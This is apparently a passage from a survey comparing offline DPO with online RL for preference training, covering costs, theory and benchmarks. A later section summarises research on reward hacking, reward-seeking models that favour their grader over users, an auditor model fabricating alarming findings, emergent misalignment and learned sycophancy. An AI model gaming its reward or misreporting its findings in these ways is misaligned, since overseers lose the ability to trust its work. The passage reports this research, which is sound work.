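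$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,u(y_w) - u(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad u(y) = \log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here $u(y)$ measures how much more likely the answer $y$ is under the policy than under the reference model. The two models start out equal, so $u$ is zero for both answers and the loss is about 0.69. Training lowers the loss by raising $u(y_w)$, for the preferred answer, relative to $u(y_l)$, for the other answer. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a predicted preference of 73% requires the ratio of $y_w$'s probability to $y_l$'s to grow about 22,000-fold. If the preferred answer has 100 tokens, this takes an increase of only about 10% in each token's probability, because the answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities.

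The loss uses no reward model or value model, and training doesn't require generating text from the policy. Because the training responses are fixed, a group can also compute the reference model's probabilities once before training and then keep only the policy in memory.

### What the derivation assumes

DPO and the reward model that PPO uses both assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which every answer has a single score and the difference between two scores determines how often people prefer one answer to the other. Zeng and colleagues show how this assumption can fail. Suppose one person ranks three answers C, A, B, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them A, B, C. Two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, and no set of scores can reproduce that. An ordinary reward model has the same weakness, so this is no reason to prefer PPO.

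The last step of DPO's derivation adds an assumption. The formula for the reward holds for the optimal policy, but DPO applies it to the policy being trained. A real network may be unable to represent the optimal policy, and the comparisons may be too few to determine it, since the loss depends only on the answers in the dataset. As Zeng and colleagues point out, DPO no longer requires the policy to be optimal for any reward, so its loss has solutions that RLHF would rule out.

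### From offline to online training

Iterative DPO is hard to classify because it generates new answers, but only between rounds of training. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Train a preference model, which is a reward model used to compare answers, on the existing comparisons.
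2. Have the current policy write several answers to each prompt, and let the preference model pick the best and the worst.
3. Train the policy on these pairs with DPO.

Steps 2 and 3 repeat, typically with a new share of the prompts each time. Each round is an offline run, but it uses answers collected from a newer policy, so the overall process falls between offline and online training.

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, a study from Meta, place methods on this scale by $s$, the number of updates before the policy's weights are copied to the generation engine again. Fully online training has an $s$ of 1, while offline training copies the weights only at the start. They call DPO semi-online when $s$ is a value such as 5, 10 or 100. Iterative DPO usually has a much larger $s$.

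Zhang and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model in 0.92 hours with DPO and in 2.67 hours with three rounds of iterative DPO. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared DPO with a fully online method on smaller models.

| Method | Updates between weight copies | When the policy writes answers | Cost compared with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | No further copies | Before training, if at all | 1 |
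| Iterative DPO | One whole round | Between rounds | 2.9 times the hours (Zhang and colleagues) |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 to 100 | In large batches during training | Not measured |
| Online training | 1 | Before every update | 8 to 90 times the GPU-hours (Li) |

A semi-online run can generate as many answers as an online one, but in larger batches. With 64 prompts per update and an $s$ of 100, the engine can answer 6,400 prompts together, so one very long answer is less likely to leave the GPUs idle. Lanchantin and colleagues do not report how much time this saves.

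Iterative DPO is easier to fit into memory than online training. A group can generate, score and train in separate stages, loading only the models each stage needs, so peak memory is about the same as for ordinary DPO. The group can also save its work between rounds, which suits clusters that limit how long a job may run.

### What fixed data do not cover

The main argument against offline training is that its data has limited coverage. As the policy changes during DPO, it starts to write answers unlike those in the dataset, and no comparison shows whether those answers are good. Online training samples the new answers and scores them with a reward model.

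*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) proved a version of this. In its idealised setting, every policy that PPO can arrive at also minimises the DPO loss, but DPO has additional solutions, some of them bad. The paper gives an example with three possible answers. The reference model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and never gives the third, and the dataset holds a single comparison, in which a person preferred the first answer to the second. DPO minimises its loss by never giving the second answer, but the loss doesn't determine how that probability is redistributed. A policy that gives the third answer 90% of the time can therefore still minimise the loss. PPO can't produce this policy, because the KL penalty rules out any answer the reference model never gives.

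The example depends on the reference model giving the third answer zero probability. Language models give almost any text some small probability, so PPO can go wrong as well. Suppose the reference model gives the third answer 1% of the time, $\beta$ is 0.1, and the reward model mistakenly scores it one point above the first. Under the optimal policy, the third answer is then more than 400 times as likely as the first. PPO still has a practical advantage, because this answer would show up in the rollouts, where a researcher could notice it and correct the reward model.

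Xu and colleagues also trained small networks on an artificial problem with eight prompts and eight answers. DPO raised the probability of one answer that the dataset didn't cover from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some uncovered answers, but the KL penalty kept PPO from favouring them.

He, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Ultra-DPO*, describe the choice between DPO and RLHF as a trade-off between two kinds of error. DPO learns from real human judgements, but the policy may no longer give the answers that were judged. RLHF trains on the policy's current answers but relies on a reward model's estimates to judge them, so it risks over-optimisation.

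There is also a good argument that online training shouldn't help at all when the reward model learned from the same comparisons as DPO. The reward model then contains no extra information about what people want, and sampling more answers can't add any. Zhang and colleagues make this argument and note that it doesn't apply when the reward model comes from a larger outside dataset. With the same data, any advantage of online training has to come from using the data better.

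### When theory favours each method

In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2026, first released in 2025), Shi, Song and colleagues worked out when each method should perform better. They assume unlimited data and perfect training, and ask whether each network can represent what it has to learn.

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
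| **Policy can represent the optimum** | Equal | DPO at least as good |
| **Policy cannot** | RLHF at least as good | Either can win |

When the policy network is too limited but the reward model isn't, RLHF learns the true reward and then finds the best policy the network allows. DPO fits the policy directly to the comparisons, and the policy that fits them best may not earn the highest reward. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which generating fresh answers for DPO doesn't help, so coverage can't fully explain the gap between the two methods. But if the policy and reward model have the same limitations, DPO on fresh answers can beat both RLHF and offline DPO.

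In experiments on GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, RLHF had the advantage over DPO when the first half of the policy's layers were frozen, and DPO had it when most of the reward model was frozen. A small lab's choice of how to save memory can therefore affect which method does better, since restricting the policy favours online training and using a much weaker reward model favours DPO.

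A small reward model isn't necessarily weak, though. It only has to judge a finished answer, whereas a DPO policy has to account, at every token, for all the ways the answer could continue. Shi and colleagues suggest that this difference is why people often get acceptable results with a reward model much smaller than the policy.

Training a reward model may also require less data than DPO. Suppose the true reward depends on only $k$ of the $d$ features that a model computes, and a group has $n$ comparisons. In a simplified task with two-token answers, Shi and colleagues prove that the reward model's error can shrink in proportion to $k\log d/n$, while DPO's shrinks in proportion to $d/n$. An earlier study they cite found that $k$ was 4.2% to 7.5% of $d$. With 4,096 features, and ignoring constants, DPO would then need roughly 1.6 to 2.9 times as many comparisons. However, the reward-model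 result requires a search over sets of features that is impractical for a large model, and the guarantee for the practical alternative isn't strong enough to establish a gap. Still, in their GPT-2 tests, with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, an ordinary reward model also judged answers better than a DPO policy when data were scarce.

### The first comparisons

Rafailov and colleagues reported in 2023 that DPO beat PPO, but a year later Xu and colleagues found that PPO beat DPO in every test they ran, on both dialogue and programming. On Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, with 28% ties. DPO improved when its training data were closer to the model's own outputs, as expected from the coverage argument.

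Xu and colleagues attribute PPO's earlier poor results to poor implementation. PPO did best with normalised advantages, a reference model that slowly follows the policy, and large batches. Large batches are the hardest of these for a group with little GPU memory, so some academic comparisons may have tested PPO at less than its best.

Ivison and colleagues (2024) found that PPO could beat DPO when it had a good reward model. Shi and colleagues also attribute the conflicting results to reward model quality. The reward model in the 2023 test was a briefly trained GPT-2 Large, so PPO was learning from poor scores. This explanation fits the published results, but it was made after the fact, and the studies also differed in their models, data and tuning.

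### How fresh the answers need to be

Lanchantin and colleagues ran a better-controlled test. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on competition maths, with a program checking the answers, and separately on 1,000 real chatbot prompts, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model scoring the responses. Offline DPO used answers written by the starting policy and labelled by the same checker or reward model as in online training. The table shows the percentage of maths problems solved and the scores on two chat benchmarks that use language models as judges.

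| Training | Updates between weight copies | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | No further copies | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

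Offline DPO achieved 56% of online DPO's improvement on maths and 46% on each chat benchmark. Semi-online training recovered almost all of the remaining improvement, except that copying the weights every ten updates left a clear gap on Arena-Hard. Using answers up to 100 updates old did no harm on maths, but the same interval was too unstable for chat, where 100 updates amount to about three passes through the prompts. GRPO was no better overall than online DPO, so in this test the age of the answers mattered more than the algorithm.

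The offline method may have been at a disadvantage for other reasons. The chat runs lasted up to 1,500 updates of 32 prompts each, or 48 passes through the same 1,000 prompts. The online policy generated new answers on every pass, while the offline run reused the same ones. More prompts, or more answers per prompt, might have narrowed the gap. On maths, the online and semi-online DPO runs also updated their reference model during training, while the offline run did not.

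Online training made the policy's answers longer because the reward model gave longer answers higher scores, and Lanchantin and colleagues had to correct for this when choosing which checkpoint to keep. Accuracy on Math500 also fell from 47.4% to 35.0% after online DPO on chat alone. They don't report that figure for offline DPO, so it's unclear whether offline training would have avoided the loss.

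The semi-online DPO experiments used 40 H200s, ten times as many GPUs as a typical academic has. The method doesn't require that many, but nobody has yet shown how it performs on four.

### Online training on small models

Li's study from March 2026 is closer to what a small group could run. Its roughly 240 runs took about 235 H100 GPU-hours in total, or about $700. The online runs used a disproportionate share of that time. Nine of them, on a 0.5-billion-parameter model, took 54 GPU-hours, while 100 runs of DPO and its variants on a model three times the size took about 30.

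The task was GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Li trained Qwen 2.5 models in three ways: supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions, DPO on pairs of the model's own answers, and online training with a form of GRPO that sampled four answers per problem and had no KL penalty.

| Accuracy (%) and cost | 0.5B model | 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6 | 31.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.0 | 54.4 |
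| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 |
| Online GRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 |
| GPU-hours for DPO | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| GPU-hours for online GRPO | 6.1 | 2.8 |

For the smaller model, online training took 46 times as long as DPO and used two GPUs instead of one, yet the result was slightly worse. Li attributes the change at 1.5 billion parameters to the larger model solving enough problems on its own to learn from its successes. A single cost ratio is also unreliable, since the online run on the larger model took less than half as long as the one on the smaller model. Li doesn't explain why.

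The 8.9-point lead over DPO overstates the benefit of online training because DPO was a weak baseline. Plain supervised fine-tuning beat DPO by 5.3 points, and online training beat fine-tuning by only 3.6. On the harder MATH benchmark, the same 1.5-billion-parameter models scored 26.6% after online training, 26.5% after DPO and 27.0% after fine-tuning. Li concludes that the choice of method matters mostly on the task the model trains for, especially where the answer must follow a set format. But formatting doesn't seem to explain much of the gap at this size, since more lenient marking changed the offline methods' scores by at most 1.4 points.

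The study included no online runs at 3 or 7 billion parameters, so it can't show whether online or offline methods are better for the models most alignment researchers would use. Extending the trend from 1.5 billion would be risky because the ranking of offline methods changed with model size. SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model, was the worst offline method on the smaller models but the best at 7 billion, scoring 85.8% against 83.9% for DPO and 76.4% for fine-tuning.

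Li's results are also weak evidence about human preferences. The online runs used a maths checker, which a confident tone never affects and which doesn't become less reliable as the policy changes, so they avoided the main weakness of RLHF. Li's largest experiment is still useful for choosing between DPO variants. It compared DPO with 19 variants over five seeds each and found none significantly better than the original, which suggests that a group short of compute shouldn't use it to compare loss functions.

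### Why DPO's win rate peaks and then falls

He and colleagues tested the coverage argument on human preferences by training Qwen2.5-7B on HH-RLHF, which has 170,000 human comparisons. As the policy moved away from the reference model, they measured how often it agreed with human preferences when used to judge held-out comparisons. They also measured its win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge preferred its answer to the reference model's.

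Under offline DPO, the policy kept getting better at ranking the held-out comparisons, but the win rate of the answers it wrote rose to a peak and then fell. In the GRPO run, reward and win rate rose together over the tested range. But while the policy was still close to the reference model, DPO had a higher win rate than GRPO at the same KL divergence.

When each method was tuned, offline and online training performed about equally well. The table shows win rates in percent against the fine-tuned starting model, as judged by GPT-5.2. The HH-RLHF figures are averages over three seeds, with standard deviations.

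| Method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 84.3 ± 0.5 | 69.1 |
| Online DPO | 81.7 ± 1.8 | 68.9 |
| PPO | 80.9 ± 3.0 | 72.5 |
| RLOO | 84.6 ± 1.2 | 69.2 |
| GRPO | 81.6 ± 1.9 | 74.2 |
| Ultra-DPO | 87.8 ± 0.8 | 78.4 |

The choice of judge affects the ranking. When a separate reward model scored the HH-RLHF answers, offline DPO ranked below all four online baselines in the table. The online methods also failed when He and colleagues let them move far enough from the reference model. The policies then disagreed with held-out human preferences more often than they agreed, a sign that they were exploiting the reward model.

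These results look very different from Lanchantin and colleagues', where offline DPO was far behind. The source of the feedback probably explains part of the difference. Lanchantin and colleagues used a strong external reward model, so every new answer it scored added new information. In He and colleagues' tests, offline DPO learned directly from a large set of human comparisons, while the online methods relied on a reward model's estimates. The size of the offline dataset may have mattered too.

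Ultra-DPO, proposed by He and colleagues, applies the ordinary DPO loss to human comparisons. It also has the policy generate new answers and scores them with the policy's own implicit reward, $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. On HH-RLHF it beat every baseline even with half the human labels. It needs no separate reward model, but it generates several answers per prompt at every step, so it mainly saves annotators' time. A lab that chose DPO to avoid generation would gain little from it.

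### Iterative gains at closer to offline cost

Zhang and colleagues looked for a way to get the benefits of iterative DPO without generating answers, and first tried to find out where those benefits come from. They used a large reward model in place of human annotators, so the true preferences were known. They trained a preference model and a DPO policy from the same starting point on the same comparisons. The preference model estimated the true preferences more accurately and was better at picking the best and worst of up to 16 new answers. This supports Shi and colleagues' view that judging answers is easier to learn than writing them.

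Their method, DP3O, passes this knowledge on to the policy through the labels. Ordinary DPO treats every comparison as certain. DP3O trains a preference model on the dataset, lets it estimate the probability $\hat p$ that the preferred answer really is better, and uses the target

$$\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\hat p$$

in place of 1. If $\hat p$ is 0.6 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the policy aims for a predicted preference of 80%. A close call therefore changes the policy less than a clear one.

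The next table shows average win rates for the 2.8-billion-parameter model with correct labels and with 30% and 45% of the labels reversed.

| Method | Hours | Correct labels | 30% reversed | 45% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.92 | 63.3 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| DP3O | 1.55 | 68.0 | 59.6 | 39.9 |
| Iterative DPO, two rounds | – | 61.8 | 44.2 | 12.8 |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds | 2.67 | 72.7 | 54.4 | 11.3 |

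With correct labels, DP3O achieved half of iterative DPO's gain over ordinary DPO, with about a third of the extra time. Zhang and colleagues call DP3O and iterative DPO comparable, but iterative DPO was still 4.7 points ahead. After two of its three rounds, however, iterative DPO was behind ordinary DPO. A group with enough compute for only two rounds might therefore do better with ordinary DPO, although each round in this experiment used only a third of the prompts.

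Iterative DPO did much worse when the labels were unreliable. The preference model learned the errors, and each new round trained the policy on more of them. Real annotators rarely get 45% of comparisons wrong, but they often disagree about tone, honesty or harm, so alignment projects are more exposed to this problem than maths projects.

DP3O's gains were smaller on ordinary models and data. Its length-adjusted score on AlpacaEval 2 was 19.3% with Llama 3 8B, compared with 18.2% for DPO, and 17.6% with Mistral 7B, compared with 15.1% for DPO. These gains are modest given the work of training a reward model as well, but a project that needs one anyway gets them with almost no extra work.

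### When the cheaper method is good enough

Offline DPO is a reasonable choice when a group has many comparisons of answers similar to its own policy's and wants to change the policy only moderately. Results from He and colleagues suggest that it can match online training under these conditions. It is also safer than PPO or iterative DPO if the only available reward model is weak or the labels are noisy.

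Anyone who uses an offline method should test the answers the policy writes, because accuracy on held-out comparisons can keep rising after those answers start getting worse. The test takes little compute. Zhao and colleagues measured a speed of about 2,600 tokens per second for an 8-billion-parameter model, at which one GPU can generate 500 answers of 400 tokens in less than a minute and a half. A judge then compares them with the reference model's answers. Repeating this for each saved version of the policy shows where the win rate peaks.

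If a good reward model is available and the dataset is small or comes from a very different model, staying fully offline could give up half the possible improvement. A group in this position can try iterative or semi-online DPO before PPO. Iterative DPO fits on the same GPUs as offline DPO, though it took about three times as long in Zhang and colleagues' test. Semi-online DPO performed nearly as well as fully online training at 8 billion parameters.

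## Which alignment questions need online training

An alignment question needs online training if the answer depends on what the policy tries during training and which attempts earn a reward. Most questions about finished models don't need it. Researchers can answer some other questions without a new online run, by using checkpoints (saved copies of a model) from one that someone else has already done.

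| Question | What an experiment needs |
|---|---|
| How often does a finished model lie, flatter or refuse? | The model, or paid access to it |
| What do its internal activations represent? | The model's weights |
| Which preference examples caused an unwanted habit? | The training data and offline training |
| Does a reward model overrate certain bad answers? | The reward model and a large sample of answers |
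| Can a monitor catch a known bad behaviour? | A model fine-tuned to show it |
| When did a behaviour appear during reinforcement learning? | Checkpoints from an online run |
| Will a policy discover a flaw in its reward? | A new online run |
| Does a different reward or set of tasks prevent that? | Several new online runs |

Researchers can learn a lot from preference data without online training. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, used open models and training data from Ai2, a US non-profit institute. Ai2 reported in September 2026 that Goodfire had predicted how preference training would change a model, traced unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and tested targeted fixes.

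### Exploiting a flawed reward

The classic experiment on over-optimisation is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges and treated its scores as the true reward. They then trained smaller reward models on its labels, trained policies against those, and tracked both scores. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the true reward roughly followed

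$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the results. The true reward peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and then falls, while the score from the smaller reward model can keep rising.

Gao and colleagues also saw over-optimisation without training a policy at all. They sampled $n$ answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. This moves the output away from the starting policy by a KL divergence of about

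$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Best-of-n sampling with 1,000 answers per prompt reaches a KL divergence of about 5.9 nats from the starting policy, and going 10 nats further would take about 22,000 times as many answers. A group that can't run PPO can therefore use sampling to study the early part of the curve of reward against KL divergence, but only online training gets far along it. Sampling also can't find an exploit that the starting policy almost never writes.

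*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) notes, citing earlier work on DPO, that offline training can also lead to over-optimisation. Over-optimisation alone is therefore not a reason to insist on online training. The stronger reason to train online is to find out which new exploits a policy learns.

In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, a recent example published by Anthropic, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained the company's Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models with hidden behaviours planted in their instructions. One reward scored how concerning the auditor's findings were, and another checked whether it had found the planted behaviour. The auditor exploited both rewards by manufacturing alarming findings or describing conclusions it hadn't established.

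Rosu and Wang then had a judge compare two investigations of the same target, and this method was harder to exploit. They also had to include targets with nothing to find to keep false alarms low. With half of each batch devoted to such training, the auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6. A fixed dataset could have taught the auditor to investigate, but it wouldn't have shown how a policy would exploit those two rewards.

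### Reward hacking and reward-seeking

Reward hacking means earning a high reward through a loophole instead of doing the intended task. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, November 2025) found that a model that learns to cheat in this way can also start to misbehave in unrelated ways. This is known as emergent misalignment, where training on one narrow bad behaviour produces broader ones.

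Reward-seeking is a more general tendency. A reward-seeking model works out what its grader (the program or model that scores its answers) wants and does that, even when its users or developers want something else. When they all want the same thing, it behaves just like a well-aligned model, so ordinary tests can't tell the two apart. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated them by changing what a model believes about its grader:

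1. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, describing a world in which the grader rewards one behaviour and another authority prefers the opposite. The other authority was, for instance, users or OpenAI's leadership.
2. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on about 20 million tokens of these documents, using LoRA.
3. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
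4. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared their behaviour.

If $p_1$ is how often the model shows a behaviour when it believes the grader rewards it, and $p_2$ how often when it believes the other authority prefers it, the gap in log-odds is

$$\log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \log\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

Log-odds are useful because a rate that starts near 0% or 100% has little room to move.

Højmark and colleagues applied the test to checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised its supervisor that it would be honest but could complete the job only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise, with log-odds calculated from the rates.

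| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Across 14 coding evaluations, the later checkpoints were also more likely to follow the grader's style preferences, such as which quotation marks to use. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, behaviour changed much less over the run. This makes it unlikely that the later checkpoints had simply become better at learning from documents.

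The evidence comes from a single training run, and the size of the trend varied between evaluations. Both sets of honesty documents also had the side effect of reducing promise-breaking on the early checkpoint to well below its original rate, perhaps because they made the model think about honesty more. Still, no offline experiment could have shown that the tendency grew during reinforcement learning.

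### How traits spread during training

Behaviour can also change in ways that the reward never targeted. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with an equation from evolutionary biology. Let $s$ measure how strongly an answer shows some trait, and let $\omega$ be the factor by which one update changes the answer's probability. The average level $T$ of the trait then changes by

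$$\Delta T = \operatorname{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

where Cov is the covariance, taken over the old policy's answers. Suppose 20% of answers flatter the user, and an update makes each of them 1.2 times as likely and every other answer 0.95 times as likely. The covariance is 0.04, so the share of flattering answers rises to 24%. The reward doesn't have to mention flattery for this to happen. Flattery only has to be more common among the answers that score well.

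If a trait is a property of the model's activations, an update can also change how strongly the same answer shows that trait, which adds another term to the equation.

Soubki and colleagues used a GRPO-style method to train Qwen2.5-0.5B on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with another person's suggested answer. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. They varied how often the suggestions were right and ran three seeds for each setting.

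| Suggestions correct during training | Runs that ended up following almost every wrong suggestion |
|---|---|
| No suggestions | 0 of 3 |
| 10% | 0 of 3 |
| 25% | 0 of 3 |
| 50% | 1 of 3 |
| 75% | 2 of 3 |
| 90% | 2 of 3 |

A correct reward can therefore still produce a sycophantic model. The models trained without suggestions answered 99% of the questions correctly, so the task wasn't too hard, but in some runs copying the suggestion was an easier way to earn the reward. The equation's final predictions, averaged over seeds, were within 0.016 of the measured change.

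Soubki and colleagues also tracked 15 internal features of a 2-billion-parameter model during 20 steps of GRPO on school maths. Features associated with high reward at the start generally became more active, and those associated with low reward became less active. Most of this change happened by the fifth step, while accuracy kept improving. A researcher who compared only the first and last checkpoints would not see when the features changed.

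The equation explains a change after it happens but can't forecast the rest of a run. It would also hold for a DPO update, so these results don't prove that sycophancy needs online training to spread. A small group could test whether it does with little compute by training with DPO on the starting policy's answers to the same questions.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The blog post *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to propose that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

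If training covers 100 environments equally, a trick that works in only one can earn reward in just 1% of training, while working out what the grader rewards can earn it throughout. Under this hypothesis, enough variety could make that reasoning the dominant strategy, even if the model rarely uses it at first.

### Fine-tuning a model to show the behaviour

Instead of running online training, researchers can write examples of the bad behaviour and fine-tune a model on them. This takes less compute and memory because it needs no generation during training and no reward model. The resulting model, often called a model organism, is also good for testing detection methods because researchers know which behaviour they trained into it. Højmark and colleagues trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership, and checked that their test identified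 whom each model was trained to please.

Model organisms can also help researchers develop fixes. In one experiment, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on Spanish answers written in capital letters. When the training prompts asked for Spanish, the model learned to use capitals but mostly did not learn to answer in Spanish by default. The same method might keep a model from learning a bad habit from its training data.

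Some findings from fine-tuning seem to carry over to reinforcement learning. Betley and colleagues demonstrated emergent misalignment in early 2025 by fine-tuning models on insecure code, months before Anthropic found it after reward hacking. Højmark and colleagues list Anthropic's study among the evidence that inoculation prompting partly prevents misalignment caused by reward hacking, though they warn that it can still generalise in undesirable ways.

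But fine-tuning can't show whether a policy would have found the behaviour by itself, because the researcher has already supplied it. Clay and colleagues found that models differed in this when rewarded only for producing an exact film quote. Qwen2-7B, which produced the quote about 3.5% of the time before training, learned it after about 40 steps without progress. Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned it. At those rates, a group of eight answers has a 25% chance of containing the quote for Qwen2-7B and a 4% chance for Qwen3-1.7B.

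Models that Clay and colleagues had first fine-tuned on the quote learned it quickly. An alignment researcher could likewise plant a rare exploit through fine-tuning, then run a short online experiment to see whether the reward amplifies it. This saves a lot of compute, but the experiment no longer measures how likely the exploit is to appear naturally.

The reward also affects what a model can learn. When Clay and colleagues gave partial credit for text that was close to the quote, models could learn the quote even if they almost never produced it at the start. A policy could learn a rare exploit in the same way if each step towards it increases the reward.

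Reinforcement learning also appears to change a model's weights differently from supervised fine-tuning. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a single direction of change in the weights accounts for most of the improvement in reasoning, and that this direction develops roughly in a straight line during training. Supervised fine-tuning and distillation (training on another model's outputs) of the same models showed neither pattern. An interpretability probe that finds cheating planted in a model organism might therefore miss cheating that developed through reward. But the study looked at reasoning, not cheating, so it doesn't show that such a probe would fail.

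### Too few GPUs or no access

The test used on o3 needs little compute. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on 20 million tokens takes about 8.4 × 10¹⁷ operations, or an hour and a half on one A100 at half its peak speed. But most academics lack access to o3's intermediate checkpoints, which OpenAI hasn't released. Apollo Research could use them because it worked with OpenAI. Without such an arrangement, a university couldn't repeat the experiment even if it had 1,000 GPUs.

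Open checkpoints solve part of this problem. Ai2 released *Olmo 3* (2025) with its training data and checkpoints from different stages of training. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a participant in ARENA, a course for people entering alignment research, repeated the reward-seeking test on the checkpoints from before and after RLVR and reported that the effect did not replicate. This could be because Olmo's training was different or because the model is less capable than o3. The failed replication doesn't refute the original result, but it shows that someone on a short course can now study the question.

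Training environments are harder to replace. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning on realistic situations that call for traits such as truthfulness improved results on a range of alignment tests, but it did not release details of its environments or data. Samyani and Jozdien (2026) therefore built their own for *Beneficial Trait RL*. They trained GPT-OSS-20B on the hosted service Tinker, using LoRA and 100 steps of GRPO. Training took 51,200 rollouts, fewer than the long run on the 8-billion-parameter Cantonese model.

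They reproduced the main results on that model but got much weaker ones on others. They suspect their synthetic data weren't good enough for newer models, which also had less room to improve. With more GPUs they could run more seeds, but they still wouldn't know how their data differ from OpenAI's.

Academics face both barriers in frontier training. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, estimates that current reinforcement learning uses around a million environments, with large runs using more than 10,000 GPUs for weeks. Training one model, Beam, generated over 100 million rollouts and used 10,500 GPUs for four weeks. That is about 7 million GPU-hours, five times the largest award in Britain's open call.

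The tasks have also become longer. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) shows data from one day of a Microsoft run in which the median software engineering rollout took 93 minutes and 249 turns. Lambert argues that complete frontier post-training is rapidly becoming less accessible, much as pretraining did by early 2023. An academic can still study a single stage or mechanism, but can't check whether it behaves the same way inside a run of this size.

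### What small online experiments have found

The sycophancy experiment shows that useful online work can be small. Each run generated 12,800 answers from a model whose weights take up about 1 GB, and all 18 runs together generated about 230,000. Most academics in the 2024 hardware survey could have run the experiment on the GPUs they already had.

Small models also make it practical to repeat a run many times. *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026), a self-described toy project, trained a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model 60 times with GRPO and let the model choose its own reward from 0 to 9. The runs used the same prompts in the same order but produced very different models. Some claimed to have feelings, one became a Party loyalist, and another praised its own answer as "a full Band 10/10". A lab that trains only one large model can't tell how much of the model's character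 came from chance.

Academic work has also found causes of misleading results. Earlier studies found that Qwen models could improve at maths even when their rewards were random. Clay and colleagues found that this effect depends on the prompts. On a narrow set of maths problems, random rewards can reinforce correct answers that the model already tends to give, but on a broad set they make its output more random and weaken its abilities. An alignment study that finds a change after online training should therefore include a run with random rewards, to check that the intended reward caused the change.

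Other small experiments test how traits and goals transfer. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a hidden trait can pass from a judge to Llama and Qwen policies through the judge's scores alone. The signal was small, and in one setting four of the eight pairs of runs collapsed into lists of English number words, so the result depended on repeated runs and careful controls. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) compared more than 100 training sequences and tested the resulting agents in over 250 unfamiliar environments. Every sequence needed its own training, which is realistic only if each run takes little compute.

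Small experiments are least informative about reward-seeking. A model has to understand something about its own training before it can aim for the grader's approval, and a 0.5-billion-parameter model may not. If the hypothesis about varied training is right, a run on a single task is also unlikely to produce reward-seeking, so not finding it there would be weak evidence that frontier models lack it.

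## Does scarce compute push academics toward offline methods?

Some researchers say they chose DPO because PPO needs too much memory, but most of them also give other reasons, and many university groups train online with only a few GPUs. Scarce compute seems to limit the size of academic experiments more than it affects the choice between online and offline training.

### What researchers say about their choice

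Pan, Tang and Niu (2023) give the plainest statement of how compute needs can favour an offline method. In *An Empathetic User-Centric Chatbot for Emotional Support*, they trained Llama 2 to play four characters from a romance game. They counted the models each method has to load, four for PPO and two for DPO, and chose DPO. They also called RLHF time-consuming and labour-intensive. They had already trained a reward model on 9,742 pairs of answers and used it to label more data, so DPO saved them the PPO stage but not the work of building a reward model.

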